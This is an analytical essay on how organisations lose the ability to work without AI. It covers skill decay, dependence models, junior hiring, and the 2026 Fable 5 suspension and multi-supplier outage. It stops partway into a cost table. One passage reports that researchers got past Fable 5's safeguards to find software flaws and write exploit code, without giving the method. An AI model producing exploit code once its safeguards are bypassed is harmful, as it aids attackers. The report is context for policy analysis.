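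Staff turnover makes the problem worse, because a firm can lose experience even if nobody forgets anything. If 10% of its accountants leave each year and their replacements learn the job only with the software, then after seven years fewer than half (0.9⁷, or 48%) will ever have done it by hand.

### How fast does a factory forget?

Economists have estimated how fast organisations forget from production records. A factory usually needs fewer hours of labour for each unit as it gains experience. Let K be its stock of experience in a given month, q the number of units it makes that month, and λ the share of experience that survives to the next month. Then:

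next month's K = λ × K + q.

If λ is 1, the factory forgets nothing. If production stops, q is zero and K shrinks by the same proportion every month.

Linda Argote and colleagues applied this model in 1990 to the American shipyards that built Liberty cargo ships during the Second World War. They estimated that only about 75% of experience survived each month, which would leave 3% after a year (0.75¹²). Peter Thompson studied the same shipyards in 2007 with better records and estimated a loss of 3.6% to 5.7% a month, which would leave roughly half to two-thirds after a year. Lanier Benkard found a similar rate for Lockheed's L-1011 airliner, with about 61% of experience surviving a year.

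The later estimates are more believable, since shipyards that lost a quarter of their experience every month could hardly have improved as much as these did. At a loss of 4% a month, half the experience is gone after 17 months without production. But these studies infer forgetting from costs, and a change in the product or the workforce can look like forgetting.

### Warheads and submarines

Makers of nuclear weapons and submarines have lost know-how despite secure funding and strong reasons to keep it. In 2000 the US government decided to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required a classified material code-named Fogbank, which the country had stopped making in 1989. In 2009 Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported that the nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew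 it had retired or left. Trouble with Fogbank delayed the refurbished warheads by at least a year and added about $69 million to the cost.

According to a 2009 account from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original process had worked partly because of an impurity in one of the raw materials. Modern cleaning removed the impurity, and the new batches failed to match the old ones. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so better record-keeping would not have preserved this knowledge.

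Designers also carry knowledge that is hard to record. After interviewing American weapons designers, the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much of the work depends on judgement about questions such as whether a small change to a warhead will matter. Designers learned this judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing the results of nuclear tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that if a generation of designers retired without successors, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. Their evidence was that countries with good information about the American bomb still needed years to build their own. Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, took almost six years from its decision to its first test in 1952, although shortages of money and plutonium explain some of the delay. The United States last held a nuclear test in 1992,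 so a designer who was 30 then is now in their mid-sixties.

Britain lost some of its ability to design submarines in the gap between designing two classes. The yard at Barrow-in-Furness finished designing the Vanguard class, which carries nuclear missiles, well before it began detailed work on the Astute class of attack submarines in the late 1990s. Its workforce had meanwhile fallen from about 13,000 to about 3,000. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, found in 2011 that the yard had lost experienced designers and struggled with new computer-aided design tools. The Ministry of Defence had also cut its own engineering staff and left more to the contractor, so it was slow to notice these problems.

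Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, sent designers and managers to help Britain from 2003. The first boat entered service in 2010, nearly five years late. Britain still had the drawings of its earlier submarines, but too few people who had recently designed one. It recovered partly because an ally was still designing submarines. Such help would not be available for a skill that every country had stopped practising. The cost of rebuilding design teams is a reason to keep them employed between projects.

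### What does an organisation lose that a person does not?

A person who forgets a skill can practise it again, but an organisation may have nobody left who ever had it. The organisation also needs three things that no single worker has.

An organisation needs records of the skills it no longer uses. Records can outlast every employee, but they contain only what somebody thought worth writing down. They also go out of date. A manual that describes how clerks settled claims in 2024, for example, won't cover later changes in the law.

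The number of experts also limits how fast a skill can spread, because each can train only a few people at a time. Suppose an organisation needs 100 skilled workers and each expert can train two people a year, who can then teach others. With ten experts left, the number triples every year, and the organisation passes 100 in a little over two years. With one expert, it needs more than four years, and with none it has to rediscover the skill, as the Fogbank engineers did with the impurity. It can delay reaching that point for a while by calling in retired staff, as Norsk Hydro did.

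People who work together also learn who knows what and whom to trust. In a 1995 experiment, Diane Liang, Richard Moreland and Linda Argote trained people to assemble radios, some alone and some in groups of three. A week later, groups that had trained together made fewer mistakes than groups of people who had trained alone. An organisation that breaks up a team and later rehires its members one by one may get back most of their individual skills but still do worse for a while.

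### Time scales, from days to decades

The table lists the losses by how long they took or how long the gap lasted. Most of the long cases became known because something went wrong. Researchers rarely study organisations that kept a skill through a long gap or rebuilt it without trouble, so the long cases probably exaggerate how often know-how disappears.

| Time | Loss | How strong is the evidence? |
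|---|---|---|
| One day to four weeks | Newly trained skills fall by about one standard deviation | Strong for laboratory tasks, weak for experienced workers |
| Hours to weeks, with AI | Learners who let AI do the work know less afterwards | Fairly strong, with several randomised trials, but gains where AI only guides |
| Three months, with AI on some days | Doctors find fewer adenomas without AI | Weak: one observational study, and a later trial found no lasting loss |
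| 6 to 13 months | Half the training gains in physical skills disappear | Strong as an average, but the rate varies by task |
| One to two years | Pilots forget how to use the flight computer | Weak: 24 pilots in one study |
| One to two years | A factory loses about half its production experience | Moderate: estimates disagree and rely on cost records |
| Several years of automation | Accountants can't do the work their software did | One detailed case |
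| One to two decades | A country struggles to make a special material or design a submarine | A few well-documented cases, all of which went wrong |
| A working lifetime | Nobody who has done the work is left to teach it | Follows from retirement ages, but nobody has measured the effect on a whole occupation |

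## Does deeper automation make the loss of human capacity sudden or permanent?

An occupation can lose its ability to work without AI even if no employer dismisses anyone. Employers only have to stop hiring. Suppose 5% of the capable people leave each year, to retire or change jobs, and nobody replaces them. After t years a share of 0.95^t remains, and it reaches half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5 years.

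Now suppose that the people who stay also lose 10% of their skill each year, because AI does the work they used to practise on. The remaining capacity is (0.95 × 0.90)^t, or 0.855^t, and it reaches half much sooner:

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.855 ≈ 4.4 years.

| Years since hiring stopped | Capacity if skills last | Capacity if skills fade 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 63% |
| 5 | 77% | 46% |
| 10 | 60% | 21% |
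| 20 | 36% | 4% |

Both rates are assumptions, and experienced workers may forget more slowly. A steady decline can still end in a sudden failure, because a fallback is useful only above some minimum level. If a payments firm needs its staff to handle 60% of normal volume by hand, they would pass a test after three years, at 63%, and fail one after four, at 53%.

### A model with a tipping point

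In these sums the rates never change. At the accounting firm that dropped its software, growing reliance and fading skill had fed each other. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe a loop of this kind with two equations:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. The first term of the first equation describes learning. People learn at rate α, but only from the share of tasks they still do themselves, 1 − D. They learn slowly when they know almost nothing and again as they approach mastery. The small number ε, set at 0.01, represents the training that lets a person with no skill start learning. The second term describes forgetting, at rate β.

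In the second equation, K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate. The parameter γ is how strongly they respond to the AI's advantage, D̄ is the group's average delegation, and δ is the strength of the social pressure.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states, one in which people have full capability and delegate nothing, and one in which they delegate everything and have no capability. With the paper's baseline rates (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ and δ both 0.5) and K at 0.85, a fully skilled group that starts by delegating 5% of its work drifts back to doing everything itself, but one that starts by delegating 20% ends up wholly dependent.

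Park and colleagues simulated 100 workers over 200 steps, at 50 levels of AI capability (K), to find the level that causes human capability to collapse. The workers' average capability stayed above 0.80 while K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at 0.90. They place the threshold near 0.85, where average capability falls most steeply as K rises. They also estimate K for real systems by dividing an AI's score on professional tests by an expert's score. By that measure, GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023 and later models scored 0.94 or more.

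### Does the evidence support the threshold?

The forgetting rates come from four studies, each of which supplies a single loss after a single period. Park and colleagues calculate the rate as

β = −ln(1 − loss) / time.

A model with one unknown always fits a single observation perfectly, so the fit is no evidence for the model. The Polish colonoscopy study found a 21% loss in 12 weeks, or 2% a week. If that rate continued for a year, the doctors would find adenomas in only about a third as many patients as before. Nobody has observed a decline that large, and the Norwegian trial found no significant loss.

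For pilots, the calculation uses a pass rate as a measure of skill. Because 38% of pilots failed some tasks, it puts the fall in average capability at 38%. But if the pass mark were 70, and 38% of pilots slipped from 72 to 69 while the rest stayed at 72, the pass rate would fall by 38 percentage points and average skill by less than 2%.

The largest test of the model uses PISA, an international school test. The average mathematics score in rich countries fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022. The test uses internet use as a proxy for delegation to AI, although the data end in the year ChatGPT appeared. The model has three parameters and explains 94.6% of the variation across 15 countries, but this is less impressive than it sounds because most of that variation consists of lasting differences between countries. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the school data can't establish a cause, and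 that existing evidence bears on the model's decay rates but not on the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

The figure of 0.85 also depends on the simulation's setup. In the equations, the independent state remains stable until K reaches 1. The simulated workers start with a capability of 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is already more capable than they are, and random variation pushes some of them into dependence. Other settings put the threshold between about 0.82 and 0.92.

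The loop itself is more plausible than the number. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, built a separate model and also found two stable outcomes, one with high skill and one with low. A more capable AI makes the low-skill outcome the end point for more people. But this happens only when people rely more on the AI as it outperforms them. If the delegated share p is fixed, skill always settles at one level,

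(1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp),

where Δ is the strength of forgetting. With Δ at 2, the value in their illustrations, people who delegate 20% of their tasks keep 67% of full skill, and people who delegate half keep 33%. A rule that fixes the share would therefore replace a possible collapse with a gradual and predictable loss. Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate their model to human behaviour either.

### Would 20% practice preserve most of a skill?

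Park and colleagues say that requiring people to do 20% of their tasks without AI preserves most of their capability. In their simulation with K at 0.9, capability ended at 0.159 without this requirement and 0.305 with it. That is 92% higher, but less than a third of full capability and only 38% of the workers' starting level. Of the rules they tried, only requiring 40% practice kept capability above 0.5, at 0.528.

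Even these results probably depend on an assumption in the simulations that the printed equations leave out, which is that AI can do about 70% of tasks, so people keep some unaided work whatever the rule. If people did 20% of all their work unaided and delegated the rest, capability in the first equation would settle below 1% of its full level at the baseline rates. To hold 80% of full capability, they would have to do about three-quarters of their work unaided. Pilots and nuclear operators keep passing their checks with far less practice than that, so the baseline rates probably exaggerate how fast established skills fade relative to how fast people recover them.

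### Is the loss irreversible?

The paper describes complete dependence as nearly irreversible. It puts the time to regain half of full capability, after people stop using AI, at about 1/(αε), or 2,000 steps. This assumes that people go on learning as slowly as they do at the very start, but in the model they learn faster as their skill returns. With no delegation, D is zero and the first equation becomes

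dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Integrating from H = 0 to H = 0.5 gives

t = ln[(0.5 + ε) / (0.5ε)] / [α(1 + ε)].

With ε at 0.01, this is ln(102) / (1.01α), or about 4.6/α. At the baseline learning rate, that is 92 steps, less than a twentieth of the stated 2,000. Elsewhere in the paper, Park and colleagues give a recovery time of 77.8 steps for the same ε, which is much closer to 92.

They also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The rates they fitted to the school tests are α = 0.013 and β = 0.004, presumably per year. At those rates, regaining half of full capability from nothing would indeed take about 350 years. But a decade of complete delegation would reduce capability by only 4%, so the society would not be recovering from nothing.

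Cutting ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 only doubles the recovery time, to 9.2/α. In the model, the loss is permanent only if ε is exactly zero, which would mean that no teacher, record or related skill survives anywhere. The Fogbank engineers came close to that and still recovered the process.

Recovery can still take too long to help. If a step is a month, 92 steps are nearly eight years, and a city can't wait that long for water. The equation also doesn't include any shortage of teachers.

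### Weaker teachers

An occupation can also lose skill while it employs as many beginners as ever. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), people learn the unwritten part of a job, such as noticing that a figure in a set of accounts looks wrong, by working beside an expert. They spend one period as novices and the next as experts, with the same skill as the expert who taught them. The best experts each teach several novices, so good practice spreads and each generation is more skilled than the last.

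Each expert's project has N tasks. Machines do I of them and novices do the rest, so the expert hires N − I novices. Suppose machines then take over Δ more tasks. After t periods, output relative to what it would have been is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1−θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θt).

Here m and h are the productivity of machines and novices, and θ is larger when a few experts are far better than the rest. The first factor is the gain from using better machines. The second is a further gain, because novices the best experts no longer need go to weaker experts, who can now run their own projects. The third is a loss that grows over time, because those novices learn less and later become weaker teachers.

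With Ide's illustrative values (N = 2.7, I = 1, Δ = 0.5, m/h = 2, θ = 0.5), every novice has a job throughout. Output is 68% higher at first, 19% higher after two periods and slightly lower after three. Judging by his discount rate, each period lasts about ten years, so the harm would take about three decades to show up in output.

Beginners can't pay for good teaching, so employers don't prevent this. A junior might work for nothing beside a leading expert, but wages can't go below zero. If a machine is worth more to the expert than free labour, the expert cuts the job, no matter how much it would have helped the junior's later career.

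The result can reverse if automation saves experts enough supervision time that they can run more projects and teach more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI points more to lost places for novices than to expanded teaching, but notes that nobody has systematically tracked where the displaced juniors go.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar describe another route to a tipping point, which *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) summarises. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what everyone knows. If AI gives them the answer, they make less effort, and shared knowledge can shrink until it settles at a low level. The summary's objection is that this result depends on how far people cut their effort, which nobody has measured.

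### Are employers hiring fewer beginners because of AI?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

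The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to assist them.

The evidence that AI caused the gap is weaker, because several other things changed at about the same time:

- **Interest rates.** Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed higher rates. But the gap kept growing long after rates had peaked.
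- **Remote work.** Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The broken ladder*, used data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four countries. Taken separately, exposure to AI and to working from home each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. Taken together, the effect of remote work remained and most of the AI effect disappeared.
- **Timing.** Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT.

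The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog estimates that remote work can explain 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment between 2017–19 and 2022–24. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap they report remains after adjusting for remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education and is smaller in national surveys. They don't claim to have measured the effect of AI.

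European evidence is also divided. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reported that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14% fall since 2022 in full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment in those occupations grew by 1.8%. But the EU agency Eurofound found no disproportionate effect on the young among people aged 15 to 29 in all 27 member states. Eurofound sorted occupations by how much workers use AI, while ifo sorted them by how much of the work AI could do.

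AI has probably reduced some entry-level hiring, but it isn't yet clear from the data by how much. Fallback capacity depends more on how many beginners learn the work than on what caused the decline in hiring. Remote work may similarly harm training, since Ide cites research in which young engineers got more feedback, and later wrote better code, when they sat near experienced colleagues.

The measured decline is much smaller than a complete stop in hiring. If entry to an occupation stayed 19% lower permanently and 5% of its workers left each year, its workforce would be about 10% smaller after 13.5 years and would never shrink by more than 19%. The experiments with learners also suggest that many of the remaining beginners would not learn to work without AI.

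### Controls, offices and forms

Skills fade gradually, but an organisation can lose the equipment for manual work in a single refit. In 2017 the crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of which touchscreen station was steering the ship, and it collided with a tanker, killing ten sailors. Two years later the US Navy decided to put physical throttles back on its destroyers. It could reverse the change because it still had the ships, the money and suppliers able to make the parts.

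Other losses are harder to reverse. Britain's copper telephone network supplied power to simple handsets, so they worked during a power cut. Phone companies plan to close the network by the end of January 2027, and the internet-based service that replaces it needs a battery in the home to do the same. The consumer group Which? reports that British banks have closed more than 6,000 branches since 2015. A bank could train cashiers in months, but to reopen branches it would also need buildings, safes and cash deliveries.

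Paper forms cost almost nothing to keep but are slow to recreate. A good claims form sets out what to ask, in what order, and what the law requires. A firm that designed its process around AI from the start may never have had one, and its staff would then have to invent a manual process during an outage.

### Software

Programming may be the occupation in which AI has taken over the most work so far. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell AI, and the share of code AI writes doesn't measure how much of the work it does, because engineers still decide what to build and check the result.

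Anthropic's change took about 15 months, too short a time for much of the old skill to disappear. If 5% of people leave and 10% of skill fades each year, as assumed at the start, about 82% of the capacity to program by hand would remain. Like Bainbridge's first generation of plant monitors, most of the engineers learned to do the work themselves before it was automated.

Engineers may lose their knowledge of a particular company's software faster than their general programming skill. Suppose a company replaces 20% of its code each year and AI writes 80% of the replacement. After three years, 49% of the code is new and AI has written about 39% of the total. If the AI became unavailable, the engineers would still know how to program, but they would have to repair a large body of code that nobody on the staff had written.

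## What happened when AI services were withdrawn?

Companies have not yet had to maintain AI-written software for long without AI, because withdrawals so far have been short or partial. In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for 19 days, and customers coped mostly by using other models. On the morning of 3 September, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all failed, so customers had fewer working models to switch to.

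### Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic received an order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, reported that the order came as a private letter from the Commerce Department requiring US permission for any such access. The order covered foreign nationals living in the US, including Anthropic employees.

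Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Checking the nationality of account holders would not have been enough. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that companies had also built the models into internal tools and AI agents, so a foreign employee could use Fable 5 without logging in to it.

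The letter cited possible use by military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim (2026), *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. A report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards prompted the letter. They had the model find software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

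Anthropic then trained a new filter, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June, the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

Reports differ on how long the suspension lasted. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counted two weeks, and *Fable’s Return and Fallout* counted three. According to Anthropic's notice, the company restored access on its own platforms on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer, which probably explains the later dates in some accounts.

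### What customers used instead

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when it was withdrawn, so hardly anyone can have come to depend on it. The security teams testing Mythos probably lost more. Anthropic had opened it to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), and many were using it to look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers had similar tools. On 14 June, more than a hundred executives from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google asked the government to lift the ban.

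Other users could switch to another model. GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from Copilot, its coding assistant, on the day of the order and told users that Claude Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models still worked. Vercel and Netlify, two web-hosting companies that pass customers' requests on to AI suppliers, also suspended it. Vercel said in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know if or when the model would return. Netlify noted in *Claude Fable 5 now available in AI Gateway* (2026) that requests naming Fable 5 would fail in the meantime. A program written to use only Fable 5 therefore stopped working until somebody changed the model's name in the code. When the model came back, Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* described a setting that automatically sends requests to another model.

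Regulated businesses can take longer to change models. Greenberg Traurig advised clients to check first whether customer contracts, data rules or their own validation procedures required a new review. Businesses that lost service would also have had little chance of compensation, since most AI contracts let the supplier suspend service to comply with the law, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya.

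None of these notices and reports describes a customer handing Fable 5's work to people. Customers didn't need to, because a slightly weaker model from the same company was available at once. The withdrawal therefore caused most of them little disruption, and it is the best evidence so far that a government can remove a single AI model without much economic damage. But the order left every other model running, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if customers lost them all.

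### Three suppliers in one morning

ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all went down at once on 3 September 2026. Outages at AI companies are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) described the simultaneous failure of all three as unusual. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reported that all three recovered within two to three hours, but the companies' own records show more variation. The times below are Pacific.

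| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | An infrastructure problem |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10:05 am | An outage at its Memphis computing centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | Main fault fixed at 8:17 am, later errors by 9:15 am | A routing error |

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the times for OpenAI's main fault, which lasted 34 minutes. All three services were therefore disrupted at the same time for at most an hour and a half. Anthropic reported raised error rates rather than a complete outage, so many users could still get through.

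Claude and Grok may have failed for the same reason. They began to fail within seven minutes of each other, and Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reported that xAI, now also called SpaceXAI, apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic also uses computers from Amazon, Google and others, which may be why Claude did not fail completely.

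OpenAI's trouble began more than an hour later. Some users guessed that people who had lost Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI blamed the routing error and nobody has confirmed the theory. Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outages that day, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were normal. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* noted that none of the suppliers linked the incidents.

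A rough calculation shows how unlikely a pure coincidence would be. Suppose each of the three services has λ outages a year at random times, each lasting d years. All three are down together when one fails while the other two are already down, which happens about

3λ × (λd)²

times a year. If each service has one three-hour outage a month, that is once in about 1,600 years. With one a week, it is once in 20 years. But outages don't come at random times, because demand is heaviest and engineers change the most during the working day. If all the weekly outages fell within the same 42 working hours, the three would coincide about every 15 months. Outages this serious are probably closer to monthly than weekly, so a link between at least two of them is more likely than not.

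### When is a second model a fallback?

A backup model protects a customer only from failures that don't affect it too. In June, Opus 4.8 was the usual replacement for Fable 5. In September, Opus 4.8 was one of the Claude models returning errors, according to International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Cursor, a coding tool that buys models from several suppliers, also had trouble, which it blamed on Grok and Claude.

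Two failures in July differed in how far users could avoid them by switching models. On 16 July an upstream fault raised the error rate for Fable 5 in GitHub Copilot to as much as 31%. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) records that users could avoid the fault by choosing another model, since the others were largely unaffected. A week later, faulty network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers simultaneously disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding tool and its service for software developers for most of a working day. OpenAI (2026) reported that the provider's automatic defences against attack caused a second wave of disruption during the recovery. Switching to another OpenAI model would not have helped much.

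Customers can reduce this risk by asking where each supplier's models run, if the supplier will tell them. Forrester analyst Charlie Dai told ITPro that companies can't judge how likely such an outage is to recur while the causes remain unclear.

AI suppliers that share no equipment may still be subject to the same government. While Anthropic was negotiating over Fable 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners approved by the Trump administration, at the government's request. Mishcon de Reya observed that an American legal or political dispute could cut off British users who had no part in it, and that no British model could match Fable 5. An organisation can avoid being cut off by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own machines. But nobody could withdraw the downloaded copies if the model turned out to be dangerous.

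The number of customers who can switch at once is also limited. If three suppliers had equal shares of the market and two failed, the third would need three times its normal capacity to serve everyone. When every model is unavailable or too busy, the work waits or people do it.

### Studies of bans and outages

Economists have used sudden losses of AI to measure what people do without it, and the best-known case is Italy. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches and network data showed a rise in the use of tools that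 hide a user's location, so part of the recovery came from people getting around the ban.

In a later study of over 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The halving may therefore reflect a few days of confusion in one sample. The ban also left other AI coding tools available, and few people had built their work around ChatGPT by early 2023.

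Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that shares in Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed ones. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2025) found that trading in US shares fell during ChatGPT outages, especially where a company had just released news. They took this as a sign that some investors use ChatGPT to interpret the news. Neither study measured how well people could do their jobs.

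Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an AI that suggested replies, which they could use or ignore. The agents resolved 15% more problems an hour with the AI. During AI outages, agents who had used it for some time still handled customers faster than they had before they got it. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, like the students in Fan's review who did the work themselves while an AI guided them. Agents who had only watched an AI answer customers would have had less chance to learn.

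Outages help researchers study the effects of losing AI because workers don't choose when they happen. But when an outage lasts only a few hours, workers can put tasks off. A programmer who waits until the afternoon to finish a piece of code looks unproductive in the morning, though the company has lost almost nothing. If the outage continued, the same programmer might have to give up tasks that can't wait. Studies of short outages can therefore overstate the output lost in an hour without AI, and they provide little evidence about the effects of losing it for a month.

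### What financial regulators require

Financial supervisors' rules on losing a supplier also cover AI. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 and treats an AI system that supports a financial service like any other information technology. A firm that buys in a service to support a critical or important function must have a documented and tested exit plan for moving that service to another supplier or bringing it in-house. The contract must also provide a transition period during which the supplier keeps providing the service.

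Those exit plans suit a supplier that is failing slowly or has raised its prices. An order like the one of 12 June leaves no transition period, and Anthropic could not lawfully have provided one by continuing to serve a European bank's staff. DORA's separate requirement that firms plan for sudden interruptions, and test those plans at least once a year, would have mattered more in June.

EU supervisors can also oversee critical technology suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19 suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. They can inspect these companies and make recommendations. As a last resort, national authorities can tell financial firms to stop using one.

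In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if its failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. A designated supplier must meet resilience standards, test its services and report serious incidents to the regulators. Shelby wrote in July 2026 that commentators expected major AI and cloud companies to be designated. British firms must keep important services within their impact tolerances whichever supplier fails, designated or not. The Financial Conduct Authority has said it does not plan separate rules for AI.

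| Measure | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU DORA | Binding on financial firms since January 2025 | Exit plans, continuity tests, a check on dependence on one supplier |
| EU oversight of critical suppliers | In force, with 19 suppliers named | Inspections and recommendations |
| UK operational resilience rules | Binding on larger financial firms | Important services stay within impact tolerances |
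| UK critical third parties regime | In force, but binds a supplier only after designation | Testing and incident reports by the supplier |
| UK joint statement on frontier AI, May 2026 | Restates existing duties | Stronger oversight of suppliers and better recovery from cyberattacks |
| Shelby's framework | A proposal by one researcher | Ranking AI uses and rehearsing fallbacks |

None of the binding rules requires a firm to keep people who can do the AI's work. A firm may comply by using a second supplier, as long as the service passes the tests.

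### Ranking AI uses by what would replace them

Shelby proposes a more specific test for AI. A firm lists every AI system behind each important service, then assigns each system to one of four tiers based on its class (substitutable, degradable or irreducible) and how much the service relies on it.

| Tier | Importance to the service | If the AI is lost | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
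| 1 | High | Nothing can take over | Tell the board, plan an exit, work on creating a substitute |
| 2 | High | Another model, simpler software or people can take over | Set limits for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing can take over | Contain it and stop critical services from coming to rely on it |
| 4 | Low | Something can take over | Ordinary monitoring |

Shelby calls an unstaffed, unrehearsed fallback "fictional" and moves any system that relies on one to Tier 1. By that standard, the software that the accounting firm dropped would have been in Tier 1, though the firm didn't know it. Shelby also wants firms to add up everything that depends on one supplier, because several minor uses of the same model can together create a critical dependence.

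Shelby's other change is to make impact tolerances cover correctness as well as time offline. An AI system can keep answering while its answers get worse, and a monitor that checks only whether it responds will miss this. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported complaints that Fable 5 was worse after its return than before, and Anthropic confirmed that some routine coding requests now went to Opus 4.8 instead. A firm that had tested its service in early June would have needed to test it again in July. Shelby admits that such checks are hard when the supplier can change the model without notice.

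The framework rests on three invented examples, and no firm has published results from using it. The September outage also exposed a weakness in Tier 2, which treats a second AI model and a trained team as equally good fallbacks for a critical service. A firm could have passed monthly rehearsals of a switch from Claude to Grok and still lost both on 3 September. Splitting the tier would fix this by ranking a critical service that can fall back only on another AI below one that can also fall back on people or simpler software. The firm could check which kind of service it has by blocking every outside AI service for a day and seeing how much of the work still gets done.

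## What does it cost to keep people able to do work that AI does?

A firm that blocks its AI services for a day may find that its staff can do very little without them. It then has to decide how much to spend on people who can work without AI. The costs include standby pay, practice time, equipment that works without the AI, tests, and the output lost when regular staff work by hand.

Suppose an insurer once needed 1,000 clerks and now needs 50, because AI makes each clerk 20 times as productive. If it lost the AI, it would want to settle a fifth of its claims by hand, which would take 200 clerks. So it signs up 150 former clerks as reservists, who have other jobs and come in one day a month. A clerk costs $60,000 a year, or $250 a day. All the figures are invented.

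| Cost | What the insurer buys | Per year |
|---|---|---|
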